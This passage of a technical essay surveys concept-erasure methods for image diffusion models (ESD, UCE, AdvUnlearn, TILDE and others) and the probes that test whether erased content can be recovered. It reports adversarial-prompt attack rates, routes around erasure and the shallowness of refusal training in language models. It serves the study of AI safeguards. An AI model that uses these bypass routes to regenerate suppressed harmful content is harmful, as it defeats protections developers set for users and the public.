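The same condition holds for the scores that a diffusion model uses. Sadat and colleagues prove that the unconditional score is an average of the conditional ones:

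∇ log p(x) = Σ p(c | x) · ∇ log p(x | c)

The weights are p(c | x), the probability that each prompt goes with this image, not the prompt's overall frequency. In the toy model, 80% of dog pictures come from the prompt "dog" (0.2 × 0.8 / 0.2), so the prediction for "dog" should dominate the unconditional score near dog pictures and contribute little near pictures of trees. To become consistent again after the edit, the model would have to change its null branch mainly where images look like dogs.

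A large gap between the null branch and the average over prompts is thus a sign of a conditioning edit. The gap would be hard to measure precisely, because nobody knows the exact mix of prompts, and even in an unedited network the two only roughly match. The prior edit in the table also has a small gap, 0.3% averaged over prompts against 0.1% unprompted, because the calculation keeps "dog" at a fifth of all prompts although dog pictures have almost vanished.

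### The bypass argument

The case against relying on a conditioning edit has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The edit changes the model's output only for some inputs.
2. Someone can run the model on other inputs.
3. On at least one of those inputs, the content keeps a real probability.
4. So someone can get the content out of the edited model.

In practice, edits often affect inputs they did not target, because the same weights serve many prompts, including the null prompt. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, a classifier's accuracy on images of the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average. Its accuracy on the other nine fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing the French horn caused the largest drop in accuracy on the other objects, from 75.8% to 49.4%.

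Leaks can also reach the null branch, which makes the unconditional prediction. In *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models*, Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined models fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion for new tasks, such as showing an object from another angle. Without a condition, these models produced images with much less detail than the original did. The researchers then replaced each model's unconditional prediction with the original Stable Diffusion's and kept its conditional prediction. For one image-variation model, this improved the FID from 8.38 to 6.68, so the fine-tuned null branch had been making the guided images worse.

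This is good evidence that training on prompted generation can change unprompted generation, but weaker evidence that an erasure edit protects the null branch. Those models were retrained much more heavily than in a typical erasure, and their unprompted generation got worse in general. To block a bypass, the change would have to make the erased content in particular less likely. The experiment also shows that the two halves of guidance can come from different networks, so a person with both models could replace a null branch that an edit had altered.

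How a developer releases the model determines whether anyone can run it on other inputs. A hosted service may accept only typed prompts, and an empty prompt may reveal little about a model with guidance built in.

The toy model makes the premise about probability look easier to satisfy than it is. At 20%, a person needs five unprompted samples on average to get a dog. For content that appears in one unprompted picture out of 100,000, a person would need 100,000 samples on average, and someone would have to sort through them. Lu and colleagues argue more generally in an early version of their paper. They assume that the edited model's predictions still carry a weak trace of the concept for some partly denoised images, and argue that adding extra noise during sampling gives a positive probability of reaching those images and producing the concept. But Gaussian noise gives a positive probability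 to almost any image, including things the model never learned, so the argument needs an estimate of how large the probability is. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* has a similar difficulty. It expresses erasure through the set of images with nonzero probability under a prompt, and a practical version would need a threshold above zero.

Even when the content appears, some of it may have come from the input. For example, if a model is given half a picture of a dog and completes it, part of the dog came from the input. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether edited models would respond to internal signals that the original model associates with a concept. Many did, even though the weights and prompts stayed the same, and random signals of matching size rarely had any effect. But the signals carried information about the concept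 from the original model, so Shi and colleagues do not rule out that the edited models built the content from that information.

The argument is strongest when the model's weights are public and the content is common in its unprompted output. It shows only that prior edits resist this one route, since a person with the weights can still train erased content back in.

### Cases that are hard to classify

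A safety edit can change only the text encoder and leave the denoiser alone. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) found that its method resisted adversarial prompts (inputs designed to bring the erased content back) much better when applied to the encoder than to the denoiser. The paper also suggests that an encoder edited for one diffusion model could be used in others.

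That portability shows that the edit is confined to the text encoder. For any given text vector, the denoiser makes exactly the same predictions as before, and putting the old encoder back fully restores the original model. Yet if the edit changes the encoder's vector for an empty string, it also changes the complete system's unprompted distribution, while the denoiser's stays the same. Whether this counts as a conditioning edit or a prior edit depends on whether users can run the denoiser itself or only the complete system. With a public model, they can usually run the denoiser.

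Editing cross-attention can change its output for the null prompt. Cross-attention multiplies each text vector v by learned matrices, so adding Δ to one of these matrices, W, changes W's output for v by Δv. The null prompt has its own text vectors, and W's output for them stays the same only if Δv is zero for each one.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, compare two ways of choosing Δ. An earlier method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), minimises the sum of two errors:

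‖(W + Δ)C₁ − WC\*‖² + ‖ΔC₀‖²

The columns of C₁, C\* and C₀ are the vectors for the targets, their anchors and the concepts to keep. The first term redirects each target to its anchor, and the second penalises changes to the concepts on the list. Because the method trades one error against the other, Li and colleagues show that the second cannot generally reach zero, and it grows as the number of targets rises. If the null prompt isn't on the list, nothing holds it in place at all. SPEED instead allows only changes for which ΔC₀ = 0, and adds further constraints that keep the output for the null prompt fixed. So SPEED is a conditioning edit by design, while UCE can shift the unprompted distribution by accident, although both edit cross-attention. Such a shift would not make UCE a prior edit unless it also made the target less likely. (Li and colleagues call their aim "prior preservation",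 but by this they mean keeping the meaning of non-target concepts.)

The ESD-x version of ESD changes only the cross-attention layers. ESD-u changes only the other layers and is trained only on prompted predictions. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for content that should disappear whatever the prompt. They used it to erase nudity and tested the model on 4,703 prompts, many of which did not mention nudity. The number of images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134.

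ESD-u looks partly like a prior edit by the "other prompts" test. But its training target is still a prompted prediction, and that target doesn't require the null branch to change. Lu and colleagues class it with ESD-x as guidance-based avoidance, largely because erased concepts reappeared in several of their tests.

Shi and colleagues' measurements suggest that the choice of layers matters for some concepts and not others, so a single label for each version of ESD would hide differences between concepts. After ESD-x erased cats, the internal signals they used brought a cat back in 74% of images, compared with 10% after ESD-u. For bicycles the figure was 100% after both versions, and for Monet's style it was zero after both.

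A language model has no null branch, so the closest comparison is between requests in the chat format and ordinary text without it. Refusal training would seem to be the deepest edit if judged by where the changes are made, because it can update every weight.

Safety training may change every weight in a model but have a much narrower effect on its distribution. The chance of a harmful answer is the chance that the model starts to answer, multiplied by the chance of that answer once it has started. Suppose training cuts the first factor from 90% to 1% and leaves the second unchanged. Harmful answers become 90 times rarer in chat, but they are as likely as before once the model starts to answer. If its continuations of ordinary documents also stay the same, this is a conditioning edit. If training makes the harmful text less likely in those documents too, it is at least partly a prior edit.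 Sampling from an empty document would rarely show which kind of edit occurred, because most harmful material was already rare there. Ordinary text that leads naturally towards the subject is a better comparison.

Telling a conditioning edit from a prior edit requires comparing the outputs of the original and edited models. The location of the changed weights can suggest where leaks are likely, but it does not determine the kind of edit.

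## How concepts are edited out of image models

In Stable Diffusion, a prompt passes through the text encoder and then the cross-attention layers before it affects the rest of the denoiser. Developers have tried to stop unwanted content at each of these points. Each method needs a target, which is the prediction the model should make instead of the one it learned. Most methods set this target only for prompts that name the concept, so any change in the unprompted predictions is a side effect of training.

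### Instructions and guidance at sampling time

The simplest approach leaves the model unchanged and adds an instruction to the prompt to forget the concept. Chatbots often follow such instructions. In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked image models to forget a subject and then draw it, and the models still drew it. Asking for a picture that did not rely on Van Gogh's style also failed.

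To find out why, they traced the instruction's effect through Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with captions. If the instruction worked at this stage, it would move the prompt's vector away from the vector for a plain photo of the concept. Across ten concepts, the cosine similarity of the two vectors (1 if they point the same way) fell by only 0.045 on average and stayed about as high as with a control prompt that repeated the concept. Deleting the concept's name lowered the similarity by 0.241, while deleting the instruction barely changed it. In the denoiser, the words of the instruction received some attention, but the share going to the concept's name fell by only about 0.004. The finished images were, on average, as similar to the concept as before.

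Classifier-free guidance makes this worse because it moves the sample towards the prediction for the whole prompt, including any name the prompt says to forget. A negative prompt works because the software subtracts its prediction, but the word "forget" causes no subtraction. The experiments covered few concepts and only CLIP-type encoders. Newer image models that use a full language model as their encoder might handle negation better.

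Safe Latent Diffusion (Schramowski and colleagues, 2022) makes the subtraction automatic. At each denoising step it steers the image away from a built-in list of unsafe concepts, including violence, nudity and self-harm, without changing the model's weights. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a use of negative prompts. Gandikota and colleagues compared its settings on prompts likely to produce sexual images. Classifiers flagged 35% of the original model's images as inappropriate, 14% with the medium setting and 6% with the maximum. Image quality on ordinary prompts got worse, with the FID rising from 14.5 to 16.9 with the medium setting and 18.8 with the maximum. Anyone who runs the model with their own code can leave out the extra guidance.

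### Retraining the text encoder

AdvUnlearn, the method in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, edits the text encoder and leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged. Training alternates between an inner search for a modified prompt that makes the current model generate the concept and an outer update to the encoder. The update uses the loss from ESD to steer generation from that prompt away from the concept. A further loss term penalises changes to the denoiser's predictions on 243 ordinary prompts, from which a language model had removed any related to the concept.

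The table gives the paper's results for erasing nudity. Attack success is the share of adversarial prompts that brought nudity back.

| Method | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

Applying ESD's loss alone to the encoder blocked nearly all the attacks but ruined the model's other images. Adding the penalty on ordinary prompts prevented most of this damage but made the model somewhat less resistant to attacks. Attacks succeeded less often for narrower concepts, at 2% for Van Gogh's style and 6% for churches. Retraining only the encoder's first layer was enough for objects and styles, but nudity required retraining many more layers.

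Without further training, the edited encoder also reduced attack success in other models, from 95.7% to 16.2% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only from 90.1% to 61.3% in DreamShaper, a less similar model. The defence was weaker against attacks that could use arbitrary vectors in place of words, which succeeded in producing nudity 39.4% of the time.

### Changing what cross-attention does with a name

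An edit to the cross-attention layers changes how the denoiser uses the text vectors without changing the vectors themselves. Forget-Me-Not (Zhang et al.) weakens the attention between the image and the concept's name. It adds noise to a few reference pictures of the concept, runs the denoiser with the name in the prompt, and records the attention weights between each image location and the name. Training then updates the denoiser to reduce the loss, which is the sum of the squared weights.

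Attention weights sum to one at each location, so any attention the name loses goes to other parts of the prompt. The training loss doesn't specify what the picture should show instead, and it has no term for other prompts or for the null prompt. However, the training is short, which limits how much else can change. Some concepts need only 35 steps, or about 30 seconds. As a baseline, the researchers fine-tuned the model to produce unrelated images when prompted with the name. This removed the concept, but details of the unrelated images appeared in pictures of other things.

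Concept Ablation, from Kumari and colleagues (2023), does specify a replacement. It belongs to a family of methods that Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, describe as training a student model to match a frozen teacher. The teacher is the original model, and the loss is

‖ε̂₁(xₜ, c) − ε_target‖²

where ε̂₁ is the student's prediction and c is the concept to erase. For Concept Ablation the target is the teacher's prediction for an anchor, c\*, so that "a Van Gogh painting" might get the response that "a painting" used to get. If the student matches this target exactly, the two prompts behave identically at every guidance scale. Any Van Gogh pictures that the anchor sometimes produces therefore remain available.

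Unified Concept Editing (UCE) redirects names in a similar way without any training. It changes only the matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values. Because each matrix acts linearly on the text vectors, minimising the sum of UCE's redirection and preservation errors is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, which *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* sets out. With one target c, the solution simplifies to

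Δ = (Wc\* − Wc) cᵀN⁻¹, with N = ccᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ

where W is the original matrix, Δ is the change to it, and the columns of C₀ are the vectors to keep. The matrix's output for any text vector p then moves by

Δp = k(p) · (Wc\* − Wc), with k(p) = cᵀN⁻¹p

The edit moves every prompt's output in the direction from the target's old output to the anchor's, and k(p) determines how far. Perfect erasure would mean k = 1 for the target and k = 0 for everything else.

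In an example where text vectors have only two entries, the target is (1, 0) and the concepts to keep are (0.8, 0.6), which resembles the target, and (0, 1), which doesn't. The formula gives k = 0.68 for the target, so its output moves about two thirds of the way to the anchor's. The similar concept has k = 0.40, so it moves more than half as far as the target despite being on the list to keep. The unrelated concept has k = −0.24 and moves the opposite way. Real text vectors have hundreds of entries, so UCE can fit a short list of distinct concepts almost exactly, but it fits long lists and closely related concepts less accurately. The null prompt's vectors also have values of k, which explains UCE's accidental effect on unprompted images.

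Like SPEED, *Double Projections* avoids disturbing the listed concepts by allowing only changes for which ΔC₀ = 0. It also computes the anchor, so the developer doesn't have to choose one, by taking the part of the target's vector that a set of safe concepts can account for. The calculation takes a few seconds.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

ESD uses the same student and teacher arrangement, but its target leads away from the concept instead of towards an anchor. Taking the logarithm of its intended distribution, p₁(x) ∝ p₀(x) / p₀(c | x)^η, then the gradient, and replacing p₀(c | x) by Bayes' rule gives

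∇ log p₁(x) = ∇ log p₀(x) − η [∇ log p₀(x | c) − ∇ log p₀(x)]

The bracket is the implicit classifier from classifier-free guidance, here with a minus sign. Converting scores to noise predictions gives the training target:

ε_target = ε̂₀(∅) − η [ε̂₀(c) − ε̂₀(∅)]

At each training step, the student first generates a partly denoised image from the prompt c. The frozen original then predicts the noise in that image twice, once with c and once with the null prompt. Combining these two predictions gives the target, and training adjusts the student's prediction for c to match it. The procedure needs no pictures, only the concept's name, because the original model supplies all the information about the concept. When Gandikota and colleagues amplified the difference between the two predictions and decoded it into an image, the image showed the patterns of the style.

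The training covers only the student's response to c, and it may leave another gap. The student generates its own training images, and fewer of them show the concept as it learns to avoid it. The student therefore gets little direct training on how to handle images that already show the concept.

Thirteen people rated how confident they were, from 1 to 5, that an image was the work of one of five contemporary artists. Genuine works scored 3.85 on average, and the original model's imitations scored 3.21. Erasing the artist with ESD-x lowered the score to 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion with the artist's name as the unsafe concept and 2.22 for an ordinary negative prompt. ESD-x also did the least harm to imitations of artists it had not erased. These scored 2.92, compared with 2.50 and 2.44 for the other two methods.

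Erasing a concept also affects, to some extent, prompts that don't use the exact words from training. Gandikota and colleagues erased five phrases that describe the Eiffel Tower without naming it, and then asked for the tower by name. The tower appeared in 79 of 100 images from the original model and in an average of 38 from the edited models. Some objects were hard to remove. A classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of images after erasure, down from 73.8%, because the model had often dropped only features such as the cross.

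A larger η erases more of the target concept but also does more damage to other concepts. For nudity, η = 1 removed 83% of cases and lowered accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%, η = 3 removed 88% and lowered it by 14%, and η = 10 removed 92% and lowered it by 34%. The last 9 percentage points of erasure thus reduced accuracy nearly four times as much as the first 83.

### How guidance multiplies the erasure

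People normally sample from an edited model with classifier-free guidance, which increases the effect of ESD. Suppose training succeeds exactly, so that the student's prediction for c equals the target, and suppose the null branch stays as it was. Substituting both into the guidance rule gives

ε̃ = ε̂₀(∅) + s [ε_target − ε̂₀(∅)] = ε̂₀(∅) − sη [ε̂₀(c) − ε̂₀(∅)]

The sampler pushes the image away from the concept with strength sη, where s is the guidance scale and η is the strength set in training. In effect, this is the same as running the original model on the prompt at a guidance scale of −sη. Gandikota and colleagues trained their main nudity model with η = 1 and tested it at s = 7.5, so for the prompt used in training, the push was 7.5 times as strong as the training target alone. At s = 0 there is no push, and the model generates exactly as it did before the edit.

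A change in the null branch would weaken this effect. Write d for the original difference ε̂₀(c) − ε̂₀(∅), which points towards the concept, and suppose training also shifts the null prediction away from the concept, to ε̂₀(∅) − κd. The strength of the push for c becomes

sη − (s − 1)κ

With η = κ = 1 and s = 7.5, the push away from the concept drops from 7.5 to 1. The effect on other prompts is worse. If the prediction for "a busy park" has not changed, guidance now subtracts a null prediction that avoids the concept. This adds (s − 1)κd, which pushes the park scene towards the concept. ESD therefore works best on prompted images when it leaves the unprompted distribution unchanged. To suppress the concept without a prompt too, a developer would have to change the predictions for other prompts to compensate.

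Some evidence suggests that the null branch stays roughly in place. In *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) erased either nudity or garbage trucks. They generated 200 images for each of a range of other prompts before and after the erasure, and used CLIP to measure how well the images matched their prompts. Erasing nudity mostly affected prompts such as "women" and "person", and erasing garbage trucks affected "bus" and "boat". The score for the empty prompt changed little in either case. But an empty prompt gives CLIP almost nothing to match an image against, so this is a weak test of whether the unprompted distribution changed.

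### Which layers to train

Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x, which trains only the cross-attention layers, for content that users have to name to get, such as an artist's style. When they erased Van Gogh by training the other layers, as ESD-u does, features of his style also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles. Developers want this wider effect when they erase nudity, because many prompts that produce nudity never mention it. At η = 3, classifiers flagged 35% of the original model's images from sexual prompts, compared with 23% after ESD-x and 12% after ESD-u.

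Bui and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 4,703 prompts from Gandikota and colleagues' main nudity test. The table shows the share of images in which a detector found exposed body parts. The strict threshold counts only confident detections, while the lenient one also counts uncertain ones.

| Method | Layers changed | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 16.69% | 2.02% |
| ESD-x | Cross-attention | 10.25% | 0.68% |
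| ESD-u | All but cross-attention | 5.32% | 0.23% |
| UCE | Cross-attention | 6.87% | 0.21% |
| Bui and colleagues' method | All but cross-attention | 3.64% | 0.06% |

ESD-u left about half as many images with nudity as ESD-x at the lenient threshold and a third as many at the strict one. Bui and colleagues conclude that training outside cross-attention has a more global effect, which suits content that people can describe in many ways. But ESD-u also trains far more weights, which could explain the difference too. UCE did about as well as ESD-u while editing only cross-attention, so the target and the way the edit is computed can matter as much as which layers are edited. All of these images came from written prompts, so the figures don't show how either version of ESD affects unprompted generation.

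Bui and colleagues' method maps the concept to a neutral prompt, such as an empty string, which corresponds to η = 0 in the ESD formula. If the match to the empty string is exact, the concept's name has no effect at any guidance scale. To limit damage to other concepts, each training step searches for the one that the edit is disturbing most and penalises changes to the model's predictions for it. Earlier methods usually protected a neutral phrase instead, which gave little protection where it was needed because neutral phrases were never among the prompts that erasure disturbed most.

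### Lowering the likelihood of the images

The methods described so far change the model's response to a prompt. Others start from pictures of the concept and try to make the model less likely to produce such pictures. The most direct is gradient ascent, one of the methods that Lu and colleagues tested. Ordinary training changes the weights to reduce the denoising error on each picture, whereas gradient ascent increases that error on pictures of the concept, which lowers their likelihood under the model. The squared error has no upper limit, so the objective sets no stopping point for training, and the model also uses the changed weights to generate other pictures.

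The task vector method gets to a similar place indirectly. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model to produce more of the concept, and then moves the original weights the opposite way:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α (θ₊ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ are the original weights, θ₊ are the weights after that fine-tuning, and α sets the strength. The fine-tuning uses the ordinary training objective, so it avoids the unbounded objective of gradient ascent. The method relies on the assumption that reversing a change in the weights reverses its effect on the images, which is plausible for small changes but harder to justify for large ones.

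Neither method necessarily edits the prior. If each picture has a caption naming the concept, the loss acts directly on p(x | c), and p(x) falls only to the extent that the conditional and unconditional predictions share weights. Training on the same pictures with the null prompt would act directly on p(x).

Lu and colleagues describe STEREO as a method that searches for adversarial prompts that bring the concept back, then fine-tunes the model against them while trying to preserve its other abilities. RECE does something similar with closed-form edits, repeatedly finding text vectors that regenerate the concept and removing them. Lu and colleagues count STEREO, along with gradient ascent and task vectors, among the methods that may have removed the concept, because it held up well in several of their tests. However, STEREO's objective mainly extends the list of prompts that the edit covers.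 A long enough list may have nearly the same effect in practice as editing the prior, but the unprompted distribution could remain unchanged.

The most explicit target comes from George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, who argue that a developer should decide which distribution the edited model ought to have before choosing a training rule. Let E(x) be an energy that is high for images showing the concept and zero for harmless ones. Among all the ways of keeping the average energy below a chosen limit, they pick the one that changes the original model's outputs least, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The solution is

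p₁(x | y) = p₀(x | y) · exp(−βE(x)) / Z(y)

where y is any prompt, β depends on the limit, and Z(y) makes the probabilities sum to one. Images of the concept lose probability, and harmless images share it out in proportion to what they had before. No anchor is necessary.

In the three-picture model, suppose the factor exp(−βE) is 1/100 for dogs and 1 for cats and trees. The prompt "dog" then gives a dog with probability 0.008 / 0.208, or about 3.8%. The cat and the tree, which were equally likely, each rise to about 48%. If a park prompt gave a dog 5% of the time before the edit, it gives one about 0.05% of the time afterward.

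George and colleagues estimate the energy from CLIP's similarity between an image and a few short descriptions of the concept, and set it to zero below a threshold. Training has to pass this judgement on the finished image back to the earlier denoising steps. For this it uses a weight Fₜ(xₜ), which is large when the partly denoised image xₜ is likely to end up harmless. The edited model should change the probability of each denoising step by the ratio

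Fₜ₋₁(xₜ₋₁) / Fₜ(xₜ)

Multiplying the ratios for a whole run cancels all the intermediate weights. If F₀ is exp(−βE) and all noise has the same starting weight, this leaves exactly the intended distribution. In practice, a second network learns the gradient of log Fₜ, and small adapters added to the denoiser's attention layers learn the matching correction.

In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a separate vision-language model judged how often each method had removed its target. The rates for TILDE were 97% for objects, 99% for characters and celebrities, and 88% for styles, compared with 74%, 97% and 55% for ESD-u. Removing TILDE's threshold raised the erasure rate for Pikachu from 99% to 100%, but the model then drew related characters only 8% of the time, down from 76%, because every image that resembled Pikachu even slightly was penalized.

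TILDE's formula would be a prior edit if it held for every prompt y, including the empty (null) prompt. The training prompts are about 30 descriptions of scenes that contain the concept, so the effect on other prompts depends on how far the adapters generalise. Extending the target to the null prompt would let guidance undo much of the erasure, as in the earlier example of a prior edit. In the three-picture model at s = 2, the prompt "dog" gives a dog 0.6% of the time if only the prompted distribution has changed, but about 37% if the null distribution has also changed by the same factor.

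### Flow-matching and autoregressive models

Nearly all of these methods began with Stable Diffusion. Moving them to flow-matching models such as FLUX is partly straightforward, because a velocity can replace the predicted noise and the guidance rule keeps the same form. *Double Projections* also reports successful closed-form edits on FLUX. Methods that depend on details of the older samplers or on a separate cross-attention layer transfer badly. *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes two training methods designed for flow-matching models. EraseAnything trains adapters with a penalty on attention, and Minimalist compares the distributions of finished images while masking individual neurons.

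Their own method, DVE, leaves the weights alone and corrects the velocity during sampling. At each step it computes the difference between the velocities for an anchor and for the concept, Δv = v(c\*) − v(c). It then measures how far the user's velocity points along that difference:

r = v(user) · Δv / ‖Δv‖

A strongly negative r means that the image is moving towards the concept. The sampler adds the correction γ(τ − r) Δv / ‖Δv‖ only when r falls below a threshold τ. The factor γ sets the correction's strength, and γ = 1 raises r to exactly τ. The threshold should leave images from unrelated prompts almost unchanged, whereas a constant correction would alter every image. Each erased concept requires two more runs of the network per step, unless the developer stores average differences in advance.

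DVE finds the concept's direction without subtracting a null prediction, so it could also suit models with built-in guidance, which lack the separate null branch that ESD's target uses. Its correction depends on where the image is heading, not on whether the prompt names the concept, so in principle it also covers unprompted generation. As with Safe Latent Diffusion, anyone who controls the sampling code can remove the correction.

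Autoregressive image models are further from diffusion. They turn an image into a sequence of tokens and predict them one at a time, as a language model does with text. ESD's target carries over on paper, with the network's scores for the next token, z, in place of the noise:

z_target = z₀(∅) − η [z₀(c) − z₀(∅)]

The derivation for guidance also carries over, and for a single token the push is again exactly sη. But Shakibania and colleagues found that a direct translation fails. In a diffusion model, both predictions are about the same noisy image. EAR, an earlier autoregressive method, instead generated one image with the prompt and another without it, and compared the predictions at the same position in each. After a few tokens the two images have little in common, so the difference between the predictions reflects much more than the concept. When Shakibania and colleagues tried to erase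 Coca-Cola's branding from a model called Liquid this way, the model lost its ability to make good images well before the branding disappeared.

In OBLIVIATE, the original model first draws an image of the unwanted concept. The method then computes two predictions over that image's token sequence, one with the prompt and one without. Training covers every position in the sequence at once. It matches the whole next-token distribution by minimising KL divergence, since many different tokens can look almost the same in an image. On a set of adversarial prompts, the nudity detection rate for Liquid's images fell from 91.6% to 3.2%.

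These training sequences come from the unedited model, so they show the concept throughout. Unlike ESD, this method therefore trains the student to steer away from images that already contain part of the unwanted content. But it does so only with the prompt c, and the student's predictions without a prompt again have no target. The missing target may matter less here than in a diffusion model. Shakibania and colleagues observe that, without a prompt, the original model tends to drift towards neutral content even when the first part of the image has begun to show something harmful.

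## Testing erased image models without the usual prompt

Few erasure methods give the model a target for the null prompt, so only experiments can show whether they change its prior. The obvious experiment is to run the original and edited models with an empty prompt and count the pictures that show the concept. This works for common content. In the three-picture model, a fifth of unprompted pictures were dogs, so a few hundred samples would reveal any large change. The test works less well for most of the content developers want to remove, because that content is far rarer.

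### Why counting unprompted pictures rarely works

If a concept appears in a share p of unprompted pictures, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a concept that appears once in 100,000 pictures, that means about 300,000 samples, which would take one processor a week at two seconds per picture. Finding no appearances in 1,000 samples shows only that the concept's share is probably below 0.3%, and the original model would nearly always pass that test too. Showing that an edit had halved the concept's share would take several million samples from each model.

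A detector that wrongly flags one picture in 1,000 would also raise about 300 false alarms in 300,000 samples, compared with about three real appearances. Some real appearances might also be unrecognisable, since pictures generated without a prompt are often poor.

To test an edited model without the usual prompt, researchers make the erased concept more likely to appear in other ways. They give the model part of a picture, add noise during sampling, steer with a classifier, or start from noise computed from a picture of the concept. Some of these aids contain information about the concept, so the result may come from the aid rather than the model. To help separate the two, researchers can run the same test on the unedited model, which shows the result when the concept is fully present, and on a model that never learned the concept, which would show how much the aid can do alone.

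### Finishing a picture that another model began

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three painting styles, generating more than 100,000 images. In their completion probe, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps to generate the concept, and the edited model finishes the noisy picture. The prompt still names the concept, so the probe changes only the image that the edited model starts from.

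The table gives the preprint's results as the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object. For the "learned vector" column, the researchers searched for a text vector that made the edited model reproduce example pictures of the concept. The last column instead gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts the edit was not meant to affect.

| Method | Name in prompt | Learned vector | Completion from step 5 | Completion from step 10 | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
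|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

For comparison, the unedited model's completed pictures scored 78.0%.

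All seven methods look successful with the ordinary prompt, but completion separates them. After only five steps from the original model, UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD brought the object back in about a third or more of the pictures, while the other three methods rarely did. STEREO's result depended heavily on how far the picture had progressed, as five more steps from the original model raised the rate at which the object returned from 3.2% to 21.2%.

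The partly drawn picture supplies some information, because the early steps settle the overall layout, but not enough to force the object to appear. The model erased with gradient ascent finished only 1.1% of its pictures as the object. Gradient ascent also made the model worse at drawing everything, but the model still produced unrelated concepts about half the time, so general damage can't explain most of that low rate. The gap between 1.1% and 42.7% must come mainly from differences between the models.

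Lu and colleagues set UCE to redirect each concept's name to an empty prompt. If the redirection were exact, UCE's 42.7% would be roughly how often the original model, given no prompt, finishes the object from a five-step start. A conditioning edit should produce a rate that high.

The low rate for gradient ascent is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues trained the gradient ascent model on generated pictures paired with the prompts that produced them, and the completion probe also uses a prompt naming the concept. The result therefore shows that the model's prompted predictions now avoid the object even when a picture of it is partly generated, but not that its unprompted predictions do. Repeating the probe with an empty prompt would be a simple way to check.

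### Filling a hole in a picture

The inpainting probe covers the middle of a picture of the concept and has the edited model fill the gap. A model edited with task vectors, a method that held up well in most of the other tests, still produced a recognisable *Starry Night* this way.

The classification scores for this probe barely separate the methods, ranging from 61.7% for gradient ascent to 69.1% for UCE and ESD-x, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. This is probably because the hole covers only 19% of the picture but the classifier uses all of it, so a church with a blurred middle is still easy to recognize. Classifying the same pictures with the hole left blank would show how much of the score comes from the area outside it.

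Lu and colleagues also measured CLIP similarity to the concept's name only inside the hole, which avoids this problem. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, task vectors 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. ESD-u did slightly better than gradient ascent here but far worse at completion. Filling the hole sensibly also depends on copying the surrounding colours and edges, which a model can do without knowing what the object is. Failing the probe can show that a model doesn't use obvious visual context, but passing it is weak evidence that the model knows the concept.

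### Extra noise

Another probe adds more random noise than usual after each denoising step, so that the sampler explores more widely instead of settling on whatever the edit steers it towards. The probe uses no picture, and the noise contains no information about churches or parachutes, so anything recognisable has to come from the model and the prompt.

One exception is that Lu and colleagues generated 24 images for each prompt and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. Choosing one image in 24 adds very little information, less than five bits, but it can greatly change the success rate. A concept with a 1% chance of appearing in each image has about a 21% chance of appearing at least once in 24 independent images.

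For ESD-u, the object came back in 27.7% of cases with extra noise and in 13% to 14% with standard samplers that add the usual amount. For UCE, the rates were 21.9% and 17% to 18%. The comparison is fair only if the standard samplers also had 24 tries per prompt. The gain for UCE is small enough that selection among those tries could explain all of it.

If the noise probe recovers an erased concept, that is strong evidence that the edited model can still generate it. In one example, the probe recovered a church from edited models after both a learned text vector and an adversarial prompt had failed. A failed probe is much weaker evidence that the concept is gone, because the sampler may not have moved far enough.

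### Steering with a classifier

Of these probes, Lu and colleagues' classifier guidance corresponds most closely to the mathematical definition of a prior. A separate classifier can replace the model's own link between a concept's name and its image, which the edit may have damaged. If the prior still contains the concept, the prior and classifier together should produce images of it.

Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise the concept in partly denoised images. At each denoising step, they moved the image in the direction that raised the classifier's confidence. They report that this recovered traces of concepts even from models that had resisted the other probes, but they support this only with example images.

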